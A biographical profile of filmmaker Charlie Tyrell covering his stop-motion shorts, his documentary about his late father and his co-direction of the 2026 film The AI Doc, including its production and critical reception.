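# Charlie Tyrell, Canadian documentary filmmaker and co-director of The AI Doc

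## Charlie Tyrell's training, commercial work and short films

Charlie Tyrell (born 1988) is a Canadian film director known for mixed-media documentaries, which combine filmed footage, recorded voices, archive material and animation. Readers who follow artificial intelligence are most likely to know him for his first feature, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), which he directed with Daniel Roher, the maker of *Navalny*. "Apocaloptimist" is the film's word for someone who takes both the catastrophic risks and the large benefits of AI seriously. The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival, and Focus Features then released it in cinemas nationwide, according to Cinemafile's *The AI Doc* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview with Tyrell.

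Before co-directing The AI Doc, Tyrell made short films and music videos, several of them animated by hand. Much of that work uses stop-motion animation, in which animators move real objects slightly between photographs so that the objects seem to move when the pictures play in sequence. The method is slow compared with generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. Tyrell and his collaborators printed thousands of photographs for one music video and spent more than three years on a documentary of about 12 minutes.

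### Hamilton, Toronto and film school

Tyrell was born and raised in Hamilton, Ontario, according to the biography on Thin Line's festival page for *Broken Orchestra*. Brooklyn Film Festival's page for *I Thought I Told You To Shut Up!!* (2015), Milwaukee's MKE Short Fest (2020) and AFI Docs' page for *Broken Orchestra* call him a Torontonian, but none gives Toronto as his birthplace. The accounts probably don't conflict, since he studied in Toronto and stayed. The National Screen Institute, a Canadian training body, describes him as Toronto-based, and Cinemafile had him living there in 2026. MKE Short Fest and AFI Docs also call him "the New Year's Baby of 1988", which, if meant literally, makes his birthday January 1.

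Tyrell tried stop-motion in high school projects before taking film studies at Ryerson University, now Toronto Metropolitan University, where he finished in 2011. In 2019 he told The Ryersonian, the university's student newspaper, that about 35 of the roughly 60 students in his class graduated. The lasting benefit of Ryerson seems to have been the collaborators he met or first worked with there. They were the cinematographer Chet Tilokani, the editor Michael Barker, and Josef Beeby, who has since edited and co-written films for him.

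IMDb's *Charlie Tyrell* lists two shorts from those years, *To Hell & Back* (2009) and *The Final Crazy* (2011). The second runs 13 minutes and follows a man who carries his drifter father's body to its resting place and thinks over their relationship, according to the plot summary in Watch That Show's *The Final Crazy*. Seven years later Tyrell made a documentary about his own late father, *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* (2018), so the subject was on his mind early. By 2015 he had also made documentaries, whose subjects Brooklyn Film Festival described as ranging from pool sharks to members of the Hells Angels.

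### Crew jobs, music videos and commercials

Tyrell, a film graduate, earned his first credits on other people's productions. IMDb lists him as assistant location manager, helping to find and look after filming locations, on 13 episodes of the prank show *Scare Tactics* between 2011 and 2013. He was location manager on the television film *The Great Martian War 1913–1917* (2013) and assistant director on ten episodes of *The Amazing Gayl Pile* (2014). These jobs involve organising schedules and permissions more than deciding how a film looks.

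Tyrell had more say in his music videos, which make up six of the 15 directing credits that IMDb lists for him up to 2021: "Right Time for Us" for The Precious Lo's (2014), two videos for Harrison, "Belly" for Keita Juma (2015), "Lovely" for McCallaman (2016) and "Venus in Heat" for Jennah Barry (2021).

The first Harrison video, "Akira", shows a boy with a big idea surrounded by 1980s objects, including a VHS tape, a DeLorean and a skateboard. Its central image is a light bulb created with visual effects. Tierney (2014) singled out Tilokani's photography for praise in *Harrison 'Akira' by Charlie Tyrell*.

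"Akira" led directly to Tyrell's next job, the video for Harrison's "You're Light". Scion Sessions, a music programme attached to Toyota's Scion car brand, had taken Harrison on, and it approached Tyrell mostly because "Akira" had done well. Tyrell described the making of the video in notes published with *Harrison 'You're Light' By Charlie Tyrell* (Brown, 2015). He wanted more of a narrative this time, and chose to show a man who stays in on a Saturday night to perfect his craft and dreams of being elsewhere. The crew shot for two days, over the last warm nights of the summer. Harrison had held a beginner's driving licence for 48 hours, and he had to drive a car borrowed from Scion's district manager. Tyrell found this "a bit nerve-wracking at times", but the car was returned undamaged. IMDb dates the video to 2014, presumably the year of the shoot; Brown wrote about it in January 2015.

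"Belly" was far more laborious. Tyrell wanted to make a moving version of the British artist David Hockney's photo collages, which combine many overlapping photographs of one scene, each taken from a slightly different position. He filmed with about 13 DSLR cameras, converted the video into still images and printed every frame. The animator Brett Long then animated the 5,000 prints by hand, which *Keita Juma 'Belly' by Charlie Tyrell* (Velez, 2015) called "a mammoth job". If the cameras ran at the usual 24 frames a second, the prints amount to about 16 seconds of footage from each camera.

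There is little evidence that Tyrell has directed commercials. *Charlie Tyrell*, a profile in the advertising trade publication shots, lists him as an independent filmmaker and names no advertisement. The closest confirmed case is "You're Light", a music video backed by a car brand. Cinemafile also credits him as director of visual segments on Amanda Mustard's HBO documentary *Great Photo, Lovely Life*.

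### *I Thought I Told You To Shut Up!!* (2015)

While doing these jobs, Tyrell was also making the short that first took him to a major festival. The film is about Reid Fleming, the "World's Toughest Milkman", a bad-tempered comic-book character the writer and artist David Boswell created in 1977. Reid Fleming won a cult following, and Warner Brothers prepared a feature about him in the 1980s, but it was never made. More than thirty years after Boswell created the character, the rights were still stuck in a contractual dispute.

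The story is awkward for a documentary because the film at its centre does not exist. Tyrell interviewed Boswell and admirers such as Matt Groening, the creator of *The Simpsons*, and the actors Ed Asner and Kevin Pollak, and he filled the rest with animation. In an email quoted in Short of the Week's *I Thought I Told You To Shut Up!!* (2015), he explained that he wanted to keep the look of the late 1970s to mid 1980s, so the team did basically all the animation by hand, including the titles: "Real paper, real ink!" Long also worked on it, with Daniel Lefebre and an outfit called FunkFuzz.

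Jonathan Demme, who directed *The Silence of the Lambs*, reads the narration. Recruiting him was a considerable achievement for a small team making a short film. Tyrell later shared some of his methods for persuading celebrities to do voice-over in a podcast episode on Acast.

The film took over three years to make and premiered at South by Southwest in Austin, Texas, in March 2015. Brooklyn Film Festival gives its length as 12 minutes, while DokuFest's listing, *I Thought I Told You To Shut Up* (2015), gives 13. It won the National Screen Institute's Blue Ant Media Award for Best Documentary. Short of the Week's reviewer thought its animation and energy lifted it well above the average talking-head film, a fair assessment since the story is largely about rights management. The reviewer also wanted more variety among the interviewees and asked whether Reid Fleming had no female fans.

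### *Go to Hell!* (2017)

Tyrell's next reasonably well-documented short is *Go to Hell!*, an eight-minute fictional comedy he wrote with Aleks Vujosevic. Triplet brothers Angus, Berkley and Calvin Leibowitz return to their childhood home after their parents die. They reminisce about their glory as children, feel ashamed of how little came of it, and decide that the only way out is to burn every trace of their existence. One database entry dates the release to 27 October 2017, and the film's page on Critic, Sir! gives the same year and length. Neither lists a festival screening, and the film drew much less attention than the documentaries Tyrell made before and after it.

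The plot is close to that of *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*, which reached Sundance three months later. In both films, children have to deal with a house or a shelf of things left by dead parents. The sons in the comedy set out to destroy what remains, while Tyrell examines it in the documentary.

IMDb lists three smaller directing jobs from the same period: the shorts *Blood, Debt & Tears* (2017) and *Hamburger* (2019), and four episodes of the series *The Book of Dog* (2018).

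### *Broken Orchestra* (2019)

In 2007 Philadelphia's public schools began to lose almost all their funding for music education. Instruments broke and nobody had the money to repair them. Ten years later Temple Contemporary, an arts venue at Temple University, commissioned *Symphony for a Broken Orchestra*, with support from the Pew Center for Arts & Heritage. Volunteers performed on the damaged instruments, using whatever sounds they could still make. The event helped pay for repairs, and the instruments then went back to students.

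Sources differ on the number of instruments. Sundance Institute's *Broken Orchestra* (2020) describes hundreds collected and fixed, while Movie Moves Me's *Sundance 2020 Review* (2020) gives more than 1,500.

Tyrell's short documentary on the project has grateful participants describe a good cause, a format that easily becomes dull. He recorded them in ordinary talking-head interviews, but he played the recordings on old television sets spread through a school and filmed a tour of the building, rather than cutting from one face to the next. The camera floats along the hallways and down a stairwell, as Film Threat describes it, and comes upon the speakers one at a time, each on a screen telling part of the story. The school is otherwise deserted, and some of its rooms hold broken instruments or their empty cases.

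Behind the Lens' *Charlie Tyrell finds art and creativity with Broken Orchestra* notes that the camera also moves closer to the screens as the speakers become more personal. The old sets and their trailing wires recall the years when every school still taught music, and the sound design uses the broken instruments themselves. The film centres on a video installation by the artist Jesse Yules, who came from the same Toronto animation scene. In *Director's Reel*, Yules credits Brett Long with sets and animation on an earlier short, *Kingdom of Frogs*.

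The arrangement conveys much of the film's argument, because viewers see what the cuts meant in an empty school full of silent instruments before anybody on a screen explains them. But the critic at Film Companion was so taken with the "almost post-apocalyptic" setting that they missed some of the interviews, and felt that the style nearly overwhelmed the sentiment. The reviewer in Unobtainium13's *SXSW 2020 Review* wanted to hear more of the orchestra. Both objections seem right, since the film has only 11 minutes 50 seconds, by Shortfilmwire's timing, to cover a dozen years of history, a building and a concert.

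*Broken Orchestra* came out in 2019, but some sources date it to 2020 because, unusually, it went online before it played at festivals. Peliplat's *Broken Orchestra* gives the online release date as 4 June 2019. The film won Best Short at the Philadelphia Film Festival and played at DOC NYC in New York that autumn, then screened at Sundance in January 2020, in the first of the documentary shorts programmes. SXSW selected it for March 2020, but the organisers cancelled that edition because of the pandemic. RDV Canada's *Broken Orchestra*, which lists most of these festivals, gives the production companies as Younger Daughter Films in Canada and Topic in the United States.

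### The people and methods that recur

Tyrell has kept much of the same crew from job to job. The table lists the main names, with a blank where no credit is known.

| Collaborator | Music videos | *I Thought I Told You To Shut Up!!* | *Go to Hell!* | *Broken Orchestra* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chet Tilokani | Photography ("Akira") | Photography | Photography | Photography |
| Colin Sigor | | Music | Music | Music |
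| Josef Beeby | | Editing | | Co-writing |
| Joe Coupal | | Sound | | Sound |
| Julie Baldassi | | | Producing | Producing |
| Kyle Fowler | Editing, photography, visual effects | Executive producing | | |
| Brett Long | Animation ("Belly") | Animation | | |

Michael Barker, the third of the Ryerson colleagues, edited *Broken Orchestra*, and DOC NYC credits the composer David Lang alongside Sigor for the music. The animators change more often than the rest of the crew. Martha Grant animated *Broken Orchestra*, which relies far less on animation than the Boswell short does.

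Tyrell's techniques extend beyond stop-motion. *Broken Orchestra* relies mainly on a moving camera and a dressed set. Like his earlier work, it reflects a liking for old, physical things, such as ink on paper, a DeLorean, printed photographs and television sets with their cables showing. Tyrell has planned a whole film on the subject, *Show Me the Past is Real*, which Field of Vision describes as a visual essay about the emotional power of objects and how people choose the ones that will represent them. Its producers are Baldassi and Mona Panchal, an executive producer of *Broken Orchestra*. It is listed as "in production", with no release year.

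In 2019 Tyrell told The Ryersonian that he also aimed to make a narrative feature. He said he was writing one with others, and that it might take a decade to make or might never happen.

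## How Tyrell made My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes

*My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* (2018) is Tyrell's best-known short and the clearest example of how he works. It is a portrait of his father, Greg, a police officer who died of cancer in 2008, when Charlie was 20, according to Singh's *Ryerson grad's film shortlisted for Academy Award nomination*. Greg had been distant with his children. Charlie expected the two of them to grow closer as he got older, but Greg died before that happened.

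Nearly ten years later, Tyrell set out to show who his father was through the things his father had left behind. But he told Short of the Week, for its review of *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*, that he had been "curating who my father was" by choosing what to keep, and that anyone who saw only those things would have no idea who Greg was. He also made the film because he was about to turn 30 and had begun to worry that he might one day forget his father altogether, he told TheWrap's *ShortList 2018* (2018).

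### The tapes and the rule about objects

Tyrell told the filmmaking site No Film School that he had been collecting his father's things for years, often from boxes his mother had put aside for the trash or the Salvation Army. Some, such as a wristwatch and a pair of glasses, had an obvious connection with Greg. Others were useless, but he couldn't throw them away.

Around 2014, Tyrell's mother found a stack of pornographic VHS tapes while cleaning the basement, and he asked her to hold on to them. He told The Ryersonian that the tapes ended up on a shelf, where visitors kept asking about them, and he had to explain that they were his dead dad's porno tapes. That gave him a title and a starting point for the film. He told Salon's *Short docs, big Oscar hopes* (2019) that several funders rejected the project and that the team didn't expect it to interest anybody.

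The main rule was that the animators could use only objects that had belonged to Greg. Tyrell told Directors Notes, another filmmaking site, that every item on screen had once been his father's. The rule was partly practical, because little footage of Greg existed. The Tyrells had no video camera at home when Charlie was growing up, so most of the footage came from aunts and uncles. Tyrell spent days scanning tapes of his cousins' dance recitals in case they also showed his father at a family party. He has also said he liked the restriction for its own sake.

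The rule changes how a viewer looks at the objects. A Costco membership card is dull to animate, but it is in the film because Greg carried it. *2019 Oscar Shortlisted Short Film Reviews* (CineFiles Reviews, 2018) describes the photographed belongings as looking almost like evidence in a criminal investigation. The comparison suits a film about a son trying to work out what happened to his father, a police officer.

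Martha Grant and Philip Eddolls did the stop-motion animation in ten days. They spent seven days at a table-top in a small studio and three on a single overhead shot of Greg's face, which measured about 10 feet by 20. Reviewers noticed the stop-motion more than any other technique, but it took up a small part of the production, which lasted about a year. Much of the remaining time was spent searching footage, editing, and talking to the family.

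Marty MacPherson added the 2D animation after the edit. Most of his work was on the subtitles, which appear in the handwriting of whoever is speaking, as do the end credits. Tyrell's mother, brother and sister could supply their own handwriting. For Greg, MacPherson had to build an alphabet letter by letter from the logbooks Greg kept as a police officer, and for Greg's mother he used old birthday cards. Tyrell told Directors Notes that everyone seemed to miss this detail. It follows from the same idea as the rule about objects, since handwriting is also something a person leaves behind.

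### The narrator and the jokes

David Wain, who directed the cult comedy *Wet Hot American Summer*, narrates the film from a script by Tyrell and Josef Beeby that refers to Tyrell in the third person. Becca Kinskey, one of the executive producers, had worked with Wain and suggested him. Tyrell wanted someone known for comedy to lighten the film, and felt afterwards that Wain had also made it more sincere.

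Tyrell told TheWrap that he used the third person because he is shy and because he found it easier to tell the story clearly when he wasn't writing in his own voice. Short of the Week's reviewer noted that the detachment also lets him stand at the centre of the film without seeming self-indulgent. This is probably his most useful choice for other filmmakers to study. Personal documentaries often go wrong when the director's feelings dominate the narration, but here a stranger reports them in a cheerful voice.

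The humour has a practical purpose. Tyrell told The Atlantic that it is hard to discuss a dead relative without "sucking all of the air out of the room", and that the tapes gave him an absurd way into the subject (reposted by the blog Subjective News Reader as *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*, 2018). He told TheWrap the title was "a bit of a gotcha" and wondered whether people would have watched a film with a weightier one. By January 2019 he was less sure, telling Salon he didn't know if this was deliberate, only that people dropped their guard whenever he said the title aloud.

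His father also had a dark and bizarre sense of humour, according to Tyrell, so the jokes are part of the likeness too.

The Kottke blog post *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* points out that the tapes feature very little in the film, and that its real subjects are family secrets, parenting and a cycle of abuse. Somebody who clicks on the film for a laugh therefore gets a history of family abuse with little warning. Paolo Kagaoan, in his In the Seats review *Canada's Top Ten Shorts Programme 1* (2019), thought Tyrell handled this well because he uses sex only for the headline and doesn't reduce Greg to one part of his collection.

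### How the grandmother came into the film

Tyrell had planned a film about his father. During production he found that he couldn't tell his father's story without also telling his grandmother's, which he told Directors Notes he had never intended to do.

Tyrell told Directors Notes that no new information had really come up, and when TheWrap asked what he had learned about his father, he said there were things he already knew but had never put into words. The Atlantic's text instead describes him finding out, through making the film, about the tragic family history behind Greg's behaviour. The film's structure did change, from a story about a father and a son to one about three generations. As Tyrell explained to Salon, his grandmother's generation did not speak about abuse, his father acknowledged it and did not continue it, and his own generation can discuss it openly.

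The sequence that most helps make this connection uses Greg's tape recorder. Late in his life, Greg was running his parents' household. His father had gone into a nursing home, and his mother had reluctantly moved into a smaller house. Greg and his mother argued, and Tyrell's mother suggested recording their conversations in the hope that it would make them politer, but it didn't. Tyrell found the recordings in film school, when he borrowed the recorder for a class project and checked the tapes before recording over them. He believes this was soon after Greg's death, and it was the first time he had heard his father's voice since then.

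The audience hears those arguments while reading them, with Greg's words in the handwriting from his police logbooks and his mother's in the handwriting she used for birthday cards. The writing conveys affection and the voices hostility, so no narrator has to explain that the relationship contained both. The recordings also show Greg as a son struggling with a difficult parent, which is more or less Charlie's position in the rest of the film.

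The watch, the glasses and the porno tapes hold the viewer's attention, but viewers learn about Tyrell's father from relatives and old recordings. At one point the narrator concedes that searching the belongings for answers "was a pretty stupid idea", and the film suggests he is mostly right. The best explanations come from people talking, as when Tyrell's mother says of her husband's trouble connecting with his children that "you bring what you know to parenting". Tyrell draws a point about inheritance from the failed search, concluding that "You can't take it with you, but you can pass it on."

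The last shot comes from a tape Greg's brother Colin made at an airstrip, when they took Greg's small plane up for a final flight before he sold it. Colin says on the tape that he wants a shot of Greg flying off into the sunset. The audience has already learned that Greg hoped to see the words "Directed by Charlie Tyrell" on a cinema screen. Short of the Week's reviewer wrote that a directing credit had rarely carried so much emotional power.

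### The secret recordings

Tyrell's mother, brother and sister talk throughout the film, and he recorded them without telling them. He told Directors Notes that he would call on the pretext of checking facts or sorting out details, then turn the call into a conversation. About halfway through production he admitted that he had been recording the whole time and, luckily, he said, no one minded. He told TheWrap that disguising the interviews as friendly catch-up calls was the only way to get candid answers, and that he owed his family "a public apology".

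Tyrell misled his relatives about the recording, but they seem to have known that he was making a film. He told Singh that they supported it from the start, although they weren't sure what it would become, and the pretext of fact-checking would make little sense if they hadn't known. The film also includes his sister's initial reluctance to appear in it.

Tyrell defended making the film in a statement for the National Screen Institute, writing that he was willing to "shelve it and lock it away" if anyone in the family, including Greg's two surviving brothers, objected to the finished version. Nobody did, and he says the production has led them all to talk about Greg more often.

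Tyrell's willingness to shelve the film if any of his family objected is a good answer to concerns about publication, because it would have kept strangers from hearing something a relative wanted to keep private. It is a much weaker answer to concerns about the recording, which he had already done by the time anyone could refuse. A sister who disliked her part would have had to ask her brother to throw away months of work about their dead father, which is far harder than declining an interview. It is also unclear whether he explicitly offered the family a veto. He told Directors Notes that they knew him well enough to know he would have put the film away.

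If Tyrell had asked permission before each call, the people he called would probably have been less candid than he wanted. But he could have told them at the end of each call, and he waited until halfway through the production.

Greg and his mother knew the recorder was running, since its purpose was to restrain them, but they had no reason to expect an audience. Greg could not give permission for any of it. His brothers were perhaps the people best placed to object on his behalf, and Tyrell deserves credit for taking them into account.

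### Release, awards and reviews

The New York Times and The Atlantic both carried *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* online, and the Times came first. Accounts differ on which outlet to credit. InsideHook describes the film as a short documentary for The Atlantic, while DOC NYC's listing credits Op-Docs, the Times's short documentary series. An archived page of the Times's *Reader Center* (2019) calls it "Our Oscar Contender From Op-Docs" and uses a picture that the paper filed under 19 January 2018, around the time of the film's festival premiere. Subjective News Reader reposted The Atlantic's text on 24 August, and the film debuted on Vimeo that autumn.

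*My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* premiered at Sundance in January 2018, in the first documentary shorts programme, according to the Sundance Institute's archive entry. It competed there for the short film jury prize but did not win. On 13 March, SXSW (2018) announced that it had won the Grand Jury Award for documentary shorts. In September it won the Vimeo Award and Best Canadian Animation at the Ottawa International Animation Festival, according to Northernstars' *OIAF Wraps with Awards* (2018). The animation prize is unusual for a documentary that consists partly of home movies and phone calls.

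That winter, the Toronto International Film Festival (TIFF) included the film among the ten shorts on its Canada's Top Ten list, which its programmers compiled after consulting critics' groups in Vancouver and Quebec (NOW Toronto, *TIFF's Canada's Top Ten list skews a lot younger this year*, 2018). The film also won the Cinema Eye Honor for nonfiction short filmmaking, which filmmakers and others in the documentary business vote on (TheWrap, 2019), and Best Short Documentary at the 2019 Canadian Screen Awards (Academy of Canadian Cinema & Television, *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*, 2019).

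The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *91st Oscars Shortlists* includes the film among the ten documentary shorts chosen from 104 that qualified, but it was not one of the five nominees. Films Fatale's *Academy Awards Project* named it the category's biggest snub. Tyrell was uncomfortable campaigning for such a personal film, and told Salon that he had made it for himself and his family.

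After the Times released the film, Tyrell received emails from strangers in different parts of the world about their own parents, losses and experiences of abuse. A therapy group in a men's prison asked to show the film to start a discussion about fatherhood. Several members of his crew had also lost their fathers to the same cancer at the same age.

Critics liked the film, with mild reservations. CineFiles Reviews found it full of life and invention, but not earth-shattering or likely to change how people look at documentary or autobiography. That seems about right. Directors had made films about dead parents before, and the family history is, sadly, a common one. The film's originality is in how Tyrell handled the material, down to the borrowed alphabet. Short of the Week praised the "cleverly edited" interviews with the family but did not mention how Tyrell had obtained them.

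## How Tyrell came to co-direct The AI Doc, and what he did on it

Tyrell got his first feature through a friend. In March 2023, *Everything Everywhere All at Once* won seven Academy Awards, and Roher's *Navalny*, a portrait of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, won for documentary feature. The following week, "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" contacted Daniel Kwan, one of the directors of *Everything Everywhere*, asked what he knew about AI, and said the technology was coming fast. Kwan and his producing partner, Jonathan Wang, decided that the public needed a clear and entertaining film about it, and they went to the *Navalny* team, whom they had met on the awards circuit. Kwan and Wang tell this story in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*.

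Roher's first answer was an emphatic no because he had just finished *Navalny*, he said at the premiere. Silverstein (2026) covered the premiere for the Sundance festival's website in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. The producers told Roher the subject was too important to refuse, and he then got in touch with Tyrell. The two had been "in each other's orbits for several years", according to TheWrap, and Tyrell calls them pals. Tyrell recalled in *The Most Insidious AI Narrative*, an Info-Tech Research Group podcast episode, that within a week they were talking about making the film.

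The project's exact start date is less certain. Tyrell puts it in the summer or fall of 2023. But *Oscar Winners Team In Bid To Make The Definitive AI Documentary* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline, reports that the producer Ted Tremper was emailing leaders of the AI industry three weeks after the Oscars. Either the producers began their research before the directors joined, or somebody has misremembered.

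Kwan knew Tyrell as a maker of short, handmade documentaries and wanted to see him turn a technical subject into something personal. Tyrell also had a private reason to be interested, because he and Roher were both expecting their first children, who were born a week apart. Roher says he proposed impending parenthood as the film's point of view on impulse during a Zoom call. In POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, Tyrell said he had the same fears and panic, and was glad to have had them off camera.

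### Who did what

Roher conducted the interviews and appears on screen. He painted a watercolour of each person as they talked, which helped him concentrate, and gave it to them afterwards. Wang valued that Roher would stop an expert to ask what a phrase meant. Tyrell worked off camera on the film's structure, and Wang remembers him watching for places where the story might feel soulless. Working off camera suited Tyrell, who had written about his own father in the third person because he was shy.

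In practice, many more people were involved. Roher told TheWrap that at times 12 directors, producers and editors were working at once, and he conceded that this was painful. The five producers also had different concerns. Wang cared most about the environment and social harms, for example, while Diane Becker pressed for more women and a wider range of voices. Tremper had to fit everybody's opinions into one film.

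This makes it hard to credit Tyrell with particular decisions about the film's argument. Its two editors, Daysha Broadway and Davis Coombe, attributed several of the main structural ideas to other people in an interview with Art of the Cut, a series about film editing. Paul Rogers, an additional editor, moved the news of the pregnancy to later in the film. The opening grew out of a short film Roher had made for his wedding.

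Tyrell's influence is much easier to see in the animation. Broadway calls him an "animation heavy director" who already had a style in mind. When he interviewed her for the job, they talked about animation at length, and she told him an editor should need a better reason to cut to it than having nothing else to show. Coombe says he had to raise any new idea for an animated scene "gingerly" with Tyrell, because each one meant so much work.

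*The AI Doc* also uses private recordings, which, with handmade pictures, were the basis of Tyrell's earlier film *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*. During the edit, the editors kept finding what Coombe calls "secret recordings" that Roher had been making with his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy. They used these to get from the frightening part of the film to the hopeful part. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, mentions animated versions of the couple's conversations. Coombe doesn't say whom Roher kept the recordings secret from, but Lindy co-wrote and performs the narration, so she presumably agreed to their use.

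### A day's work for less than a second

A stop-motion studio in Toronto made most of the animation. Broadway mentions a "Phil" there, possibly the Philip Eddolls who had worked on *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*. According to Coombe, a day of shooting produced less than a second of film, not counting the time spent building sets and puppets. All the stop-motion for *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* had taken ten days.

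The team also scanned and animated sketches from the notebook in which Roher constantly draws. When he has a panic attack in front of his parents, the drawings flash past, which Tyrell thought was a good way to show an existential crisis. No Film School's *The AI Doc Breakdown* lists Dragonframe, which controls the camera in stop-motion work, the 3D program Blender and the effects program After Effects among the software the crew used.

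While the animators worked, the editors needed placeholders for the missing sequences. For a section on AI's promise and peril, Broadway blurred the animated sequence from *Harry Potter and the Deathly Hallows* and added titles describing what would replace it. For the section on the race between companies, and between the US and China, to build the most capable AI first, she used footage of the video game Mario Kart. She wanted her colleagues to feel the change of pace before the animation was finished.

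The main difficulty was that AI changed faster than the team could animate it. A stop-motion director has to commit to a scene months before it is finished. By the time the editors came to use them, ideas that had seemed essential were common knowledge, and some of the interviewees' metaphors no longer fit. Coombe remembers the team having to cut scenes with beautifully built animations.

The most ambitious plan was a small animated film inside the documentary, with its own screenplay, showing one future in which humanity handles AI well and another in which it doesn't. Broadway edited a storyboard version and recorded temporary voices herself. She was excited by the idea of viewers suddenly finding themselves in a grand narrative film, but the team dropped the animated film.

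The filmmakers also replaced the animated version of the AI race with a montage of news reports from around the world. Coombe says they did this because by that point the film had moved from humor to laying out the danger, and because the production had more or less run out of money for animation. Broadway thinks the news footage works better anyway, since it shows viewers who know AI mainly from amusing videos that people are discussing it seriously.

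The crew had built an expensive mountain set for a scene in which it was known as "Bullshit Mountain". After the filmmakers moved away from that idea, Coombe suggested using the set where Roher talks about feeling that he is climbing a mountain. It became "Anxiety Mountain", and it now leads into the interviews with the heads of the AI companies. The set could be reused because a mountain can stand for almost any struggle, whereas a model built to explain how a particular AI system worked in 2023 would have been much harder to repurpose.

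The producers had hoped to finish in about a year, but the film took almost three, only partly because of the animation. Tremper's first 80 or so emails brought six replies, and the company heads didn't agree to appear until late in the process. The team spoke to roughly 140 people before choosing whom to film. More than 40 appeared on camera, and their interviews filled 3,300 pages of transcript. Broadway edited about 22 versions of the opening. One early idea was to show Roher astonished by an image generator after he asked it for a monster made of excrement. By the time the editors had to choose an opening, most viewers had tried something similar, and the scene was no longer interesting.

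### Handmade images and the rule about AI

Tyrell told POV Magazine that he wanted a handmade "and therefore human made" film, to contrast with AI and with digital images in general. He likes the fingerprints on a puppet and the small errors that show somebody touched it. He believes people respond to these because they are tactile creatures themselves. He also thinks the animation gave Roher's character room to reflect. But he called the handmade approach "just an aesthetic choice", which is a reason not to read the whole film as a protest. He had already worked this way for years when he was asked to make a documentary about AI.

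Stop-motion was slow, but it had the practical advantage of not dating the way AI-generated images do, though Tyrell doesn't claim this himself. He recalls that in September 2023 image generators produced dreamlike pictures of people with six fingers. Such mistakes are now rare, so if the team had used generative AI for the animation at the start of production, those scenes would probably have looked old by the time the film opened.

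The filmmakers allowed some AI-generated images in the film. Tremper told Info-Tech Research Group that all the generative AI in it is labelled. Tyrell's account was slightly looser. He said such images are either labelled or, in most cases, appear as archive material, including clips from news reports. The principle is that nobody should mistake a generated image for something the filmmakers made or filmed. Roher is similarly fairly open to AI-generated images as an aesthetic choice in other people's documentaries, if a clear on-screen marker identifies them.

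The team did use AI behind the scenes. Adobe's automatic transcription let the editors search the raw interview footage quickly. Tremper tried every AI tool he could while persuading people to take part, partly to understand how the tools worked, and Tyrell says the team sometimes used them to research possible storylines. No Film School says the team avoided AI in its creative workflow. That distinction seems fair, because searching a transcript is very different from generating a scene, although choosing which sentences to keep is also creative work and the software made it faster.

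### What critics made of it

Critics had few complaints about the animation itself. Silverstein found it smart, playful and good at breaking down complicated ideas, though he was writing for the festival that had selected the film. Tallerico considered Roher's curiosity a strong way into the subject and liked the film, but called it "sometimes-overdirected".

Critics disagreed much more about the personal story. Screen Daily's reviewer (2026) thought that Roher's attempts to personalise the subject got in the way of rigorous investigation, and that his willingness to believe each speaker in turn left the film "toothless". The reviewer wanted the kind of tough questions Roher had put to Navalny. In Documentary magazine, *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026* (anlen and Cizek, 2026) listed the existential musings of a first-time father. anlen and Cizek named no films and said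 they had seen every item on the list more than once, but the description fits The AI Doc.

The harshest review came from Emily Bender, a computational linguist and critic of the AI industry who appears in the film. She had agreed to an interview because she thought the director wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026), she and the journalist Decca Muldowney call it a naive film disguised by high production values. They object that it lets interviewees make false claims unchallenged, such as that AI can generate images "from scratch", when the systems depend on enormous collections of existing pictures.

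Muldowney and Bender also noticed that Roher can't have gone on quite the journey the film presents. He appears to speak first to people who expect catastrophe, then to enthusiasts, then to others who help him find a position between the two, but many of the clips in the third part come from interviews that viewers have already seen. The editors' account largely supports this. They arranged the interviews in large blocks, returned to several key people more than once, and saved the company heads for the end, partly because those interviews came late and partly to give an "otherwise academic essay" some plot. Coombe says that many of Roher's reaction shots come from other moments in the same interviews, although the best ones are genuine.

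Documentary editors often rearrange material, but doing so matters more here than it might in a memoir because the order supports the film's conclusion. Viewers watch Roher hear the worst, then the best, and settle somewhere in the middle, and they may assume that a sensible person who listened to everyone would end up there too. But the filmmakers chose that sequence in the editing room. Shaping the material was Tyrell's part of the job, so he shares responsibility for that choice, though nobody outside the group of 12 can say how much.

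Tyrell defends the personal story on the grounds that people would not otherwise sit through the film. He told TheWrap that many viewers would "detach" from 90 minutes of talking heads and need emotional "lily pads" between the heavier passages. This argument is partly persuasive. The film runs 104 minutes and assumes no knowledge of AI, and Tremper says his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, understood it. Kwan says a heavy ChatGPT user at a screening for high school students came away questioning his own habits. Both anecdotes come from producers promoting the film, but the viewers in them are the kind Tyrell had in mind.

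The argument doesn't address Screen Daily's main complaint. A film can give viewers places to rest and still show an interviewer pushing back. Tyrell had already shown how to do this in *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*, where a cheerful narrator admits that the director's whole plan was stupid. *The AI Doc* could have challenged its experts more in this way, and animation would have been a good way to do it.

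Tallerico's biggest criticism was that the filmmakers let enthusiasts describe a wonderful future without asking enough about who could afford it. This is surprising, since Tyrell names the wealth gap among his main worries about AI. Perhaps it happened because a dozen people with different priorities had to agree on a cut.

### Release and awards

The AI Doc premiered at the Ray Theatre in Park City, Utah, on 27 January 2026, in Sundance's Premieres section, and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. It streamed on Peacock before reaching Netflix in the US on 15 September for a ten-month run. Films from Universal and its label Focus Features usually follow this path, according to Moore's *Sundance Documentary 'The AI Doc'* (2026). In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology welcomed the chance to reach hundreds of millions of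 people, though it is not a neutral observer, since its co-founders appear in the film.

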